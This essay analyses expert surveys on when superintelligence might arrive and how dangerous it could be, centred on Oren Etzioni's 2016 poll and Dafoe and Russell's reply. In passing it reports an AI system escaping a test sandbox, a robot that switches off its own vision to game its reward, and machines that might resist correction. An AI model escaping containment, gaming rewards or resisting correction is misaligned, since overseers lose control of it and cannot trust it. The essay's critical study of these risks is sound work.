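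The respondents were eminent. Although the poll was anonymous, 44 of them gave their names. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, a Turing Award winner at Stanford, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google. (Etzioni did not report how any of them had answered, and a name on the list doesn't imply agreement with him. Hinton signed the 2023 statement on extinction.)

Etzioni also asked directly when superintelligence would arrive, while Müller and Bostrom had left their readers to work out a date. The "never" option gave doubters a simple way to answer. Dreyfus had refused to fill in the earlier questionnaire because he rejected its premise, but he could have answered Etzioni's question by choosing "never".

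Etzioni's article opens with a Newsweek headline, "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out", and with Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb. A newspaper reader might well have thought that researchers expected a superintelligence soon, and Etzioni wanted to correct that impression. His poll is strong evidence against it, since none of the 80 Fellows expected a superintelligence within ten years and only six expected it within 25.

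The earlier survey's sample was also open to criticism, because most of the answers came from people who had attended events in Thessaloniki or Oxford that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Etzioni instead objected that Bostrom relied on groups such as the participants in the Thessaloniki conference and the members of the Greek association, and had not accounted for using "data collected in Greece". That objection was weaker, since the Thessaloniki participants had answered online more than a year after the conference and only 26 of the 170 answers came from the Greek association.

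Etzioni also wrote that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, but Müller and Bostrom had published both in their joint paper. Etzioni did not mention the TOP100 authors, the group most like his own respondents.

Etzioni also objected more broadly to Bostrom's method. He wrote that assessing risks with numbers was a job for actuaries, who work from data, and that Bostrom's book consisted largely of "philosophical arguments, fables, and metaphors". But actuaries estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and no such records exist for superintelligence, nor does a poll of Fellows supply them. Etzioni admitted that surveys have "limited scientific value" and are very sensitive to wording and to the choice of respondents, but he defended his own as an improvement on the one kind of data that Bostrom had used.

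He considered extrapolating from the abilities of existing machines but thought this difficult, because nobody had a measure of progress towards human-level intelligence. Programs already beat every human at chess and Go. But when his institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a New York State eighth-grade science exam, Carmichael reported that none of the 8,000 competing teams scored above 60%, even though they had to answer only the multiple-choice questions. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview from about the same time, he contrasted the 30 million positions that the Go program AlphaGo had processed with the little that a student has to study before a test. These were good reasons to doubt that superintelligence was near in 2016, but like the poll, they concern when it would arrive.

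### The comments he printed

Etzioni printed three of the Fellows' comments, including the one about centuries. In another, a Fellow wrote that AI was competing with millions of years of brain evolution. The Fellow added that programs could match or beat people at a single purpose, but that the world is not neatly divided into single-purpose problems.

In the third comment, an anonymous writer called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats to humanity, and was tempted to describe him as the "Donald Trump" of AI. Etzioni later apologised for quoting the comment.

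All three comments support Etzioni's side. He did not report how many comments he received or how he chose these three, so they can't show what most of the Fellows thought. Only one respondent in the article addresses the danger, and that respondent attacks Bostrom's character and job without giving any reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe.

### Three headlines

The article has had at least three headlines. Dafoe and Russell quoted the first, and its subtitle, in their reply. RedQ, posting just after the article came out, cited it as *Are the Experts Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence?* The reply's title, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, reads like an answer to that version. By November 2019, when AI Impacts looked the article up, it was called *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might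 Think*. Its web address still contained the first headline, which also appears in a list of Etzioni's selected works at the University of Washington.

The poll doesn't support the first headline, because Etzioni didn't ask the Fellows about a threat. The second is a fair question, but he didn't ask it. The third is milder than the first but has the same fault, and its truth also depends on what "you might think". An accurate headline would have been something like "Most leading AI researchers in poll don't expect superintelligence within 25 years".

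The text of Etzioni's article stayed much closer to his evidence than the headline, which denied that experts thought superintelligence a threat. He counted "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the "many valid concerns about AI", alongside jobs and autonomous weapons. He wrote that the data did not support the prediction that superintelligence was on the foreseeable horizon. He went further when he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more, since he thought it might eventually become a threat.

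Other writers drew a stronger conclusion from the poll. RedQ wrote that most scientists in the field considered superintelligence "fiction", although 60 of the 80 Fellows had said it would arrive.

### Intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni did argue that superintelligence would be safe, using the distinction between intelligence and autonomy that Naam had quoted. He had made this argument in a December 2014 essay responding to Musk and Hawking. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a notice from his university department, quotes his comparison with a calculator, which never starts calculating on its own. He added that AI was at a very early stage and that programs could not yet pass science tests for ten-year-olds.

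In a 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni used AlphaGo as his example, calling it "a savant" that did not even know it had won. People expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because the intelligence they know best is their own.

If Etzioni was right about autonomy, a superintelligence could arrive next year without threatening anyone, but if he was wrong, a late arrival would only postpone the danger. The first headline therefore needed an argument about autonomy, which the poll couldn't provide. Etzioni could have learned how many Fellows agreed with him by asking them whether a superintelligent machine would act on goals of its own.

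Etzioni's argument also depends on people continuing to build machines like calculators rather than ones like Omohundro's chess machine, which has a goal and the means to pursue it. He did care about this kind of problem. A contributor to the forum thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* pointed out that in 1994 Etzioni co-wrote one of the most widely read mainstream papers on the long-term safety of AI, though it wasn't about superintelligence.

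### Canaries in the coal mine

By 2020 Etzioni was tired of arguing about when superintelligence would arrive. In Stanford HAI's interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said that he thought it was "a ways off", that others replied it could come in five years, and that it was "very hard to prove a negative". So he proposed warning signs in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners once took underground, which collapsed if there was poisonous gas.

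He proposed four:

- A program formulates its own learning problems. In 2020 people still chose what a machine should learn, collected and labelled the data, and defined success. Etzioni compared machine learning to baby penguins that "fish" by swallowing what their parents bring them.
- Self-driving cars reach the level of human drivers, including in unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
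- An AI doctor interviews patients, considers complications and consults colleagues, instead of only reading scans.
- A program holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one."

Etzioni's canaries improved on the poll in one respect, because anyone can check whether one has fallen. He said that as long as none had, superintelligence was still hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries" away. If one fell, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he thought Andrew Ng was "entirely correct" to compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

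In the 2020 LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"*, a critic went through the article line by line and agreed that most of the canaries were good, but disputed that they would give "ample time" to prepare. The critic argued that a sign that superintelligence is close can't also guarantee a long wait, and that preparation might take many years. The critic compared Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun.

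They also disagreed about how small the risk was. Etzioni likened Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to act as if God exists. He wrote that arguments of that form can justify almost anything, since one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes Christians. The critic answered that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was larger than the chance of one's house burning down, and people insure their houses. Etzioni's objection is good if the probability is tiny but fails if it is a few per cent. His canaries could not be used to tell which it was, because he gave no estimate of how long after one collapsed human-level AI would come.

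By December 2026, some of the canaries, or warning signs, have appeared in full and the others in part. Chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject and answer the trophy question correctly. AI agents plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write up the results, though they are still weak at inventing new training methods. The critic had expected machines to need more than ten years to formulate their own learning problems. AI systems have outperformed physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests, but they do not yet do a doctor's whole job. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas, so they cannot yet do everything a human driver can.

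By Etzioni's own test, then, Ng's comparison no longer holds. Others had meanwhile taken up the idea of looking for such signs. *Artificial Canaries* describes a method for identifying them and gives preliminary examples for high-level machine intelligence and for uses of AI that could undermine democracy.

Etzioni's recent writing is mostly about nearer-term problems, as he had long recommended. In an August 2026 installment of *Etzioni on AI*, his column for the technology site GeekWire, Etzioni (2026) agreed with Bill Gates that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the taxes that pay for the safety net, but he rejected two of Gates's three remedies.

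In an October column, Etzioni described a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whom the headline calls a "doomer". That summer an OpenAI system had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and the two disagreed about whether this was a case of rogue AI or human error. That question is close to the distinction Etzioni had drawn in 2014 between autonomy and intelligence. But they agreed that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should have only the access they need.

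## The Dafoe–Russell reply and Etzioni's answer

In November 2016 MIT Technology Review published a reply by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe to Etzioni's article, which it had run about six weeks earlier. They accused Etzioni of designing a worse survey than Bostrom's "and then misinterpreting the results". Russell had answered Etzioni's poll. Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale, and that year he helped with a larger survey of machine-learning researchers, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

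Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni had misinterpreted the results. Their claims about the two surveys are less well supported, and one relies on a figure that can't be confirmed from the published data.

### A poll without a question about threat

According to its subtitle, Etzioni's article gave the opinion of "the people who should really know" on whether AI threatens humanity. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he hadn't asked anyone about a threat, while Bostrom had. They were right, and Etzioni did not dispute the point in his response.

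Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", which Etzioni described as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline then presented the experts as unworried. Bostrom would presumably have chosen the same answer, since he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom believed that superintelligent AI was a threat, although both did.

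Russell's case shows that a late date doesn't imply a lack of concern, though not how common such cases are. Dafoe and Russell wrote that "presumably" many other respondents would be surprised as well, but of the 54 Fellows who gave Russell's answer, anywhere from one (Russell himself) to all 54 could have shared his worry.

Dafoe and Russell also offered an alternative headline for the same poll: "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". This works well as a joke about headlines, but it would be about as bad a summary as the original. A Fellow who thought superintelligence was 60% likely to arrive some day would have picked a date over "never" without considering it inevitable.

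### Distant dangers

Dafoe and Russell complained more broadly that Etzioni had ignored Bostrom's argument and attacked his dates. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict its date with precision.

That is true of the book, but Etzioni had some excuse for thinking that dates mattered to Bostrom. Bostrom compared humanity to children with a bomb who, in the passage BioEdge quotes, hear "a faint ticking sound" when they hold it to their ear. His joint paper with Müller also gave two reasons for doing research "before it is too late", one of which was that experts thought superintelligence likely within a few decades.

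Dates matter less to the case for starting work now than Etzioni supposed, but the case still requires that superintelligence not be extremely far off. If the research takes decades, people who expect superintelligence in 50 years should begin soon, while those who expect it in 500 years can leave the work to their descendants, who will know far more about the machines. The Fellow who commented "centuries most likely" therefore had a reason to wait that Russell did not have, but Etzioni's poll put them both in the same row.

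Dafoe and Russell wrote that if we ignore catastrophic risks because most experts think they are more than 25 years away, we should also ignore climate change. The comparison refutes the idea that nothing beyond 25 years deserves attention. Etzioni evidently didn't hold to that idea himself. In his interview with Carmichael the same year, he predicted that in 25 years "driving will be a hobby".

The comparison with climate change is less helpful in deciding what to do. Carbon dioxide emitted today warms the planet for a long time, so every year of delay in cutting emissions adds to the damage. Delaying AI safety research does harm only if the research takes a long time and people can do useful work before they know what the machines will be like. Andrew Ng denied that such early work could be useful.

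Muehlhauser had made a similar comparison, more carefully, in his 2014 essay for the World Economic Forum. He wrote that the study of AI risk might be where research on ozone-damaging chemicals was in 1980, and that people would then soon learn the challenge was easier than pessimists feared. Or it might be where climate research was in 1975, when a few scientists had gathered an initial case but there was no consensus. He didn't claim to know which. The climate science that Dafoe and Russell's readers were thinking of had four more decades of evidence behind it.

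### Benefits, famous names and autonomy

Etzioni had complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore how AI could help prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this argument nonsense. They compared it to saying that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are failing to consider the benefits of cheap electricity. They added that Bostrom expected a splendid future if people succeeded in controlling AI.

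The Müller–Bostrom answers support Dafoe and Russell on this point. On average, the TOP100 respondents saw a real chance of harm but thought good outcomes nearly three times as likely.

Etzioni's complaint still holds in a narrower form. He told Carmichael he thought preventable medical error was the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals. If public alarm delayed software that catches such errors, patients who might have lived would die. That is a reason not to delay the software, but it isn't an objection to the research Dafoe and Russell were asking for.

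To show that people can warn of a danger without calling it imminent, Dafoe and Russell named Alan Turing, I. J. Good, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. All four had died by the time the reply appeared. This doesn't affect the point about imminence, but it makes their views poor evidence of what experts thought in 2016.

Dafoe and Russell traced the risk to "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", and said Wiener had stated the problem in 1960. This answers people who imagine that the worry is about malevolent, conscious robots, but it doesn't answer Etzioni's older argument that a machine can be highly intelligent without acting on its own, like a calculator. Dafoe and Russell said little about this disagreement, though it mattered most. Neither survey covered whether people would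 deploy superintelligent machines to pursue objectives instead of consulting them.

### Comparing the surveys with numbers

Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with those Bostrom cited. They referred to a "detailed analysis" but did not include it in the article. Readers can roughly test the claim using the published medians.

The median TOP100 answers can be used to estimate the chance of superintelligence within Etzioni's 25 years, which run from March 2016 to March 2041. A researcher who gave the median answer to every question would put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The same researcher would put the chance of superintelligence at 5% within 2 years of HLMI and 50% within 30.

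The medians alone don't determine the answer, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

- The chance of HLMI rises evenly from zero in 2016 to 10% in 2024, and then evenly to 50% in 2050. That makes it 36% by 2041.
- The chance that superintelligence has followed rises evenly from zero to 5% in the first 2 years after HLMI, and then evenly to 50% at 30 years.
- The length of the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.
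- The researcher's views haven't changed since 2013, and the two surveys' definitions of superintelligence are close enough to treat as one.

An early HLMI leaves more time for superintelligence to follow before 2041, so the table splits the calculation by the date of HLMI.

| HLMI arrives | Chance of that | Average chance that superintelligence follows by 2041 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2024 | 10.0% | 35.5% | 3.6% |
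| 2024–2039 | 23.1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| 2039–2041 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Total by 2041 | 36.2% | | 7.6% |

So the researcher sees roughly an 8% chance of superintelligence by 2041. If we don't assume that the chances rise evenly, the figure could be as low as 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) or as high as 25% (0.5 × 0.5). It could be higher still for someone who thinks that an early HLMI would also improve quickly. But at any figure up to 25%, the researcher thinks superintelligence is at least three times as likely to come later or never as to come by 2041, and so would not choose either of Etzioni's first two options.

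That leaves 92% to split between "more than 25 years" and "never". Müller and Bostrom didn't ask about anything later than 30 years after HLMI, but the medians imply at least a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2100 (0.9 × 0.5), so at least 37% falls between 2041 and 2100. "Never" could be the likelier answer only if nearly all of the remaining 55% went to it. The researcher would then have to believe that a superintelligence that hadn't followed HLMI within 30 years would almost certainly never come. That is possible but odd. The natural choice is "more than 25 years", which two-thirds of the Fellows chose, so Dafoe and Russell were right on this point.

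(The 7.6% looks very like the 7.5% of Fellows who expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years. This is a coincidence. The first number is one imaginary person's probability, and the second is a share of real people.)

However, the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any group would have agreed with Etzioni's Fellows. The next table shows the same calculation for the median respondent in each Müller–Bostrom group.

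| Group | Chance of HLMI by 2041 | Chance of superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| TOP100 | 36% | 8% |
| EETN | 38% | 10% |
| PT-AI | 39% | 11% |
| AGI | 52% | 21% |
| All | 51% | 17% |

Even the typical AGI respondent, who thought HLMI slightly more likely than not by 2041, would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni would then have counted that respondent among the people who thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The option was so wide that a group whose median date for HLMI was 2300 could also have chosen it. The poll therefore did not refute the dates in Bostrom's survey, but it hardly supports them either.

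Dafoe and Russell had a shorter argument for the same conclusion. They wrote that more than half of Bostrom's respondents put even a 50% chance of HLMI more than 25 years away. That holds for the TOP100 authors, whose median was 2050. The median for the whole sample was 2040, which was 27 years away when the survey closed but 24 years away when Etzioni sent out his poll.

### The Fellows who said "never"

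A quarter of the Fellows, 20 out of 80, answered "never", and these are harder to reconcile with the earlier survey.

In the Müller–Bostrom survey, 7 of 170 respondents clicked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, the closest equivalent to Etzioni's "never" option. At that rate, 3 of the 80 Fellows would have answered "never" in Etzioni's survey. Even by a much looser standard, only 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would never arrive, while 25% of the Fellows chose "never" as their single best answer about superintelligence.

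The surveys asked people to imagine different machines, which could explain this. A Fellow could expect machines that match a typical human at most jobs and still rule out a machine with more wisdom and social skill than the best human minds. The TOP100 answers are consistent with some of that group holding this view, since about half of them gave superintelligence a 50% chance or less of following human-level machines within 30 years.

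The 7 doubters might also have been concentrated among the most-cited authors. If all 7 were in the TOP100 group, they would make up 24% of its 29 respondents, almost exactly the Fellows' share. Müller and Bostrom didn't break down the "never" answers by group, so nobody can rule this out from the paper, but there is no particular reason to believe it.

Or people who thought superintelligence was a hopeless idea may have ignored Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, as Hubert Dreyfus did, and answered Etzioni's because it offered an option that matched their view. If so, the earlier survey missed a sizeable body of opinion, and the two results conflict. "Entirely consistent" is too strong a description of them. The Fellows who expected superintelligence to arrive late fit the earlier results easily, but those who expected it never to arrive fit only if many researchers believed in HLMI but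 not in superintelligence.

### The 15% figure

Dafoe and Russell used the TOP100 answers to show what experts thought about danger. They wrote that more than half of those respondents saw a "substantial (at least 15 percent) chance" that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is the best single number in the reply because it measures how many respondents were worried and, unlike a mean, doesn't depend on a few extreme answers.

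The finding also rests on far fewer people than it seems to. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers", but did not say that 29 answered. More than half of 29 is at least 15 people. If the 29 had been a random sample of the hundred, 15 out of 29 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. They weren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger.

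Müller and Bostrom's paper does not contain the figure either, since it gives only mean answers for harm. The TOP100 mean for the two bad outcomes together was 21%, which leaves the number of individuals who reached 15% largely undetermined. All 29 could have done so, or 3 could have been certain of a bad outcome while the other 26 gave it about 12% each. The paper therefore cannot confirm or refute "more than half".

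Müller and Bostrom's *Questionnaire* (2014) directed visitors to PT-AI's results page for the experts' answers, but the page does not currently include the individual answers that would settle the matter.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't quite support the reply's title, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, because it combines existential catastrophe with "on balance bad", which might mean mass unemployment. On average, the 29 TOP100 respondents gave the milder outcome a 13% chance and catastrophe 8%. With that 8% mean, at most 16 of them could have given catastrophe alone 15% or more, and only if almost all the others had given it 0%. The number who saw a substantial existential risk was probably well below half.

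Dafoe and Russell also left out some comparisons that favoured Etzioni. They called his survey inferior without mentioning that it had a higher response rate than the TOP100 group and nearly three times as many responses. They also wrote as if Bostrom had surveyed only the hundred most-cited authors, though 141 of his 170 responses came from the other three groups. Etzioni had objected to two of those groups by name, but the reply did not mention either.

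Dafoe and Russell chose the respondents most like Etzioni's Fellows, which was the right comparison, but they should have said how few there were. They were hardly trying to make the experts look more frightened. The PT-AI and AGI groups put the probability of a bad outcome at 35% and 36%, so including everyone would have produced a more alarming number.

### Etzioni's response

MIT Technology Review printed a short response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, beneath the reply. He wrote that he was "delighted" that Dafoe and Russell seemed to agree with him on three critical matters.

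Etzioni first agreed with Dafoe and Russell that people should refrain from personal attacks. They had accused him of making one, and he conceded the point. He apologised for quoting the anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he hadn't meant to endorse the comparison, and that he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and Bostrom had accepted.

Etzioni also said that Dafoe and Russell agreed that scientists should assess statements about AI risk "based on data", and that his article had offered unique data. They did use survey results to rebut his, but their main complaint was that he had attacked Bostrom's data without addressing Bostrom's argument. That argument raises questions a poll can't answer, such as whether a machine with badly chosen goals would resist correction.

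The last supposed agreement was that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Both sides complained about the media, but about different errors. Etzioni objected to coverage that made superintelligence sound close and deadly. Dafoe and Russell objected to the idea that the danger comes from machines spontaneously turning malevolent, and they wanted readers to keep taking the danger seriously.

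Etzioni wrote that he differed with Dafoe and Russell on "many of the details" and that "time will tell". He did not explain why he had inferred a lack of worry from a question about dates, and he didn't mention Russell's own answer to the poll, the 15% figure or the climate comparison.

### The White House report

Etzioni added that a White House report on AI had allayed his concern about the media "to some extent". He meant *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the National Science and Technology Council published on 12 October 2016, three weeks before his response. The Council coordinates science policy across the US government. Its staff had held five public workshops and received 161 written submissions.

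Much of the document would have pleased him. Two senior science officials wrote in the covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed humans in broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years. The Council's technology committee defined "General AI" as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system was "at least decades" away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

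The committee offered no survey of private-sector experts to support the consensus. Its footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years away, to "centuries from now". The committee also cites the Müller–Bostrom survey as a useful example of how to track expert judgement, and reports that half the respondents saw at least a 50% chance of human-level General AI by 2040. If the chance rises evenly between the survey's median dates, the typical respondent saw about a 41% chance by 2036, the end of the officials' 20-year period. The figure for the TOP100 authors is about 28%, which is also too high to call "very unlikely".

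The committee also wrote that 80% of the respondents believed human-level General AI would eventually arrive. Müller and Bostrom hadn't asked that question. The number probably comes from the 83.5% who didn't click "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, or the 82% who didn't say no research method would ever contribute to it. The committee's summary of the survey covers whether and when such machines would arrive but omits what the respondents said about harm.

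Its footnotes include a counterpart to Russell's favourite story about Rutherford, which he and Dafoe repeated in their reply. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Eminent scientists have therefore badly overestimated the pace of progress as well as underestimated it. The committee also cited a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on the officials' figure of 20 years.

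Dafoe and Russell did not mention the document, but they could have quoted it as well. The committee wrote that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence. It recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", and wanted the government to watch for milestones that might signal the approach of General AI. MIRI, which Muehlhauser had run, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Mlot (2016), in *White House*, covered the document for PCMag under a headline that included the words "don't worry about killer robots".

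Both sides could cite it because the committee had avoided choosing between them. The committee argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified, because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems.

The submissions gave this some support. Bostrom's institute recommended research on how to supervise a learning system when human feedback is scarce, and on how to stop one from earning its reward in unintended ways. The committee discussed both problems, using a paper by Google researchers and others about a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. A researcher could work on that problem without having an opinion about superintelligence.

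The AAAI, whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, combined the two positions in its submission. It wrote that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects" of superintelligent AI as Bostrom described it, though it gave no figure. It added that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research, but it also called research to make AI safer and more robust "urgently needed".

The committee's argument works only if the policies are modest. If a superintelligence had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a government might want a far larger research programme than ordinary safety problems would justify, or might want to slow some projects down. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, argued that the committee had understated AI's future impact and so made weak recommendations. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods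 of every advanced AI system.

President Obama was asked about Bostrom's book in a Wired interview that MIRI quoted. He saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If people could see it coming over three decades, or five, he said, then "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to figure it out. Four years later, Etzioni proposed much the same thing, calling the warning signs canaries. Dafoe and Russell wanted work on the risk to begin before any such signs appeared.

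## The 2016 survey that asked machine-learning authors about timing and harm

When the reply to Etzioni appeared in November 2016, Allan Dafoe had already helped run a larger survey on both timing and harm. He and Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans conducted it between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered (21%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presented the main results.

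### What it fixed, and what it didn't

Most of the answers in the Müller–Bostrom survey came from people who had attended conferences on the philosophy, theory or future of AI. The 2016 survey sampled researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML. Publishing there doesn't indicate an interest in superintelligence, so this sample was much closer to the working researchers both sides claimed to speak for.

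The invitation also revealed less about the survey's subject. Müller and Bostrom had told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence*. Grace recalled telling people only that the survey was about "progress in the field", and offering them money to respond. The welcome page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, doesn't mention risk either. Someone with Hubert Dreyfus's opinions would have found nothing to object to until they started the survey. Some people may have started, objected and left, since only three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the question about harm.

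The response rate was still lower than Etzioni's 41%. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. The non-respondents had been in the field longer (11 years against 9) and had more citations (about 4,500 on average, against 2,700). Grace and colleagues call such differences small, but the citation gap is substantial. The differences probably didn't distort the dates much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines. The comparison can't show whether the two groups had different views about harm.

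Machine-learning authors might not have been typical of AI experts, since machine learning is only one part of AI. In a 2017 survey, Toby Walsh asked a broader range of experts an almost identical question about dates. The later version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median date for an even chance was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning authors.

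Grace and colleagues improved on Etzioni's poll mainly by asking better questions. They asked for probabilities instead of a single choice between broad periods, and they asked separately about dates, harm and the value of research. To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, they gave each person a random selection of questions, so many of the results rest on fewer than the full 352 respondents. Only 259 people were in the group that directly estimated when human-level machines would arrive, and some of the narrower forecasts rest on fewer than 30 answers.

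Some complaints about the Müller–Bostrom survey also apply to this one. Respondents who doubted that human-level machines would exist still had to assume they would in order to answer the question about harm. Richard Sutton's objection that nobody had said what to compare a future with such machines to applies here too. The survey also did not offer "never" as an answer, so it can't be used to check the finding that a quarter of AAAI Fellows chose it.

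The people who ran the survey were not neutral either. Dafoe took a side in the dispute that autumn, and in the paper they thank Bostrom "for inspiring this work" and thank his institute and the Future of Life Institute for supporting it. But the last answers came in more than two months before Etzioni's article, so nobody could have written the questions to win that particular argument.

### When, and for what

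Grace and colleagues kept Müller and Bostrom's term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defined it much more strictly, as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition avoided the ambiguous phrase "most human professions" used in the earlier one. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

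Each respondent gave three dates or three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 9 years (by 2025) and 50% within 45 years (by 2061).

A few extreme answers can move an average like this a long way, and a minority who expected HLMI very soon had made this one earlier. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent who supplied dates saw a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities saw only a 1% chance within ten years.

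A smaller group of 97 received a different version. They first estimated when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Finally, they gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave this an even chance of happening within 122 years, by 2138.

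The forecast for full automation was 77 years later than the one for HLMI. But full automation can't come after HLMI, because a machine that is better than people at every task can do every job. The gap was even wider among respondents who gave probabilities for the next 20 years, with a median of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

Different people answered the two versions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But random groups from the same profession gave dates most of a century apart for nearly the same event, and the gap reappeared when the survey was repeated in 2022 and 2023. A writer could quote 2061 to report that experts expected human-level machines within a lifetime, or 2138 to report the opposite.

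Forecasts also differed widely by where respondents had studied. On average, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America within 74. The gap was similar between China (28 years) and the United States (76), the two countries with the most respondents. Forecasts for truck driving were almost the same, at 10.2 years for Asia and 10.6 for North America, but those for retail sales were 10 and 20 years.

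In the 2016 survey, researchers' citation counts made no detectable difference to the dates they predicted, but forecasts differed by 44 years depending on where the researchers had studied. This complicates an assumption made on both sides of the earlier dispute, in which Etzioni, Muehlhauser, and Dafoe and Russell all treated the most eminent researchers as the ones to ask. Nobody in that dispute had asked how many of the AAAI Fellows or the most-cited authors had studied in Asia.

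On superintelligence, Grace and colleagues asked how soon after HLMI there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. The TOP100 authors had also given it a 50% chance within thirty years, so the 75% figure that Müller and Bostrom used for their summary matched neither group's answer.

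### How bad

The harm question was almost the same as in the Müller–Bostrom survey. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Grace and colleagues replaced the undefined "existential catastrophe" with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. They add up to only 80% because each median can come from a different person.

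The paper gives medians for harm, whereas Müller and Bostrom's gives means, so its 5% is not comparable with their 18% or with the TOP100's 8%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 3% of the 2016 respondents put at least a 50% chance on extremely bad outcomes. Together with the 5% median, that limits the mean for the worst outcome to between about 4% and 29%, a range too wide to show whether these respondents were more or less worried than the earlier groups.

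The 3% is more useful than the mean would have been. Unlike the 18% that newspapers had mistaken for a share of experts in 2015, it is a real count of people who thought catastrophe at least as likely as not, and it came to about 11 out of the 355 who answered. (That total is from Grace's own post, and is three more than the paper counts as respondents.)

Very few machine-learning researchers expected disaster, but at least half of them put the chance of an outcome on the scale of human extinction at 5% or more if HLMI arrived. That is higher than the 3% chance of crashing at which Müller had said anyone would get off a plane.

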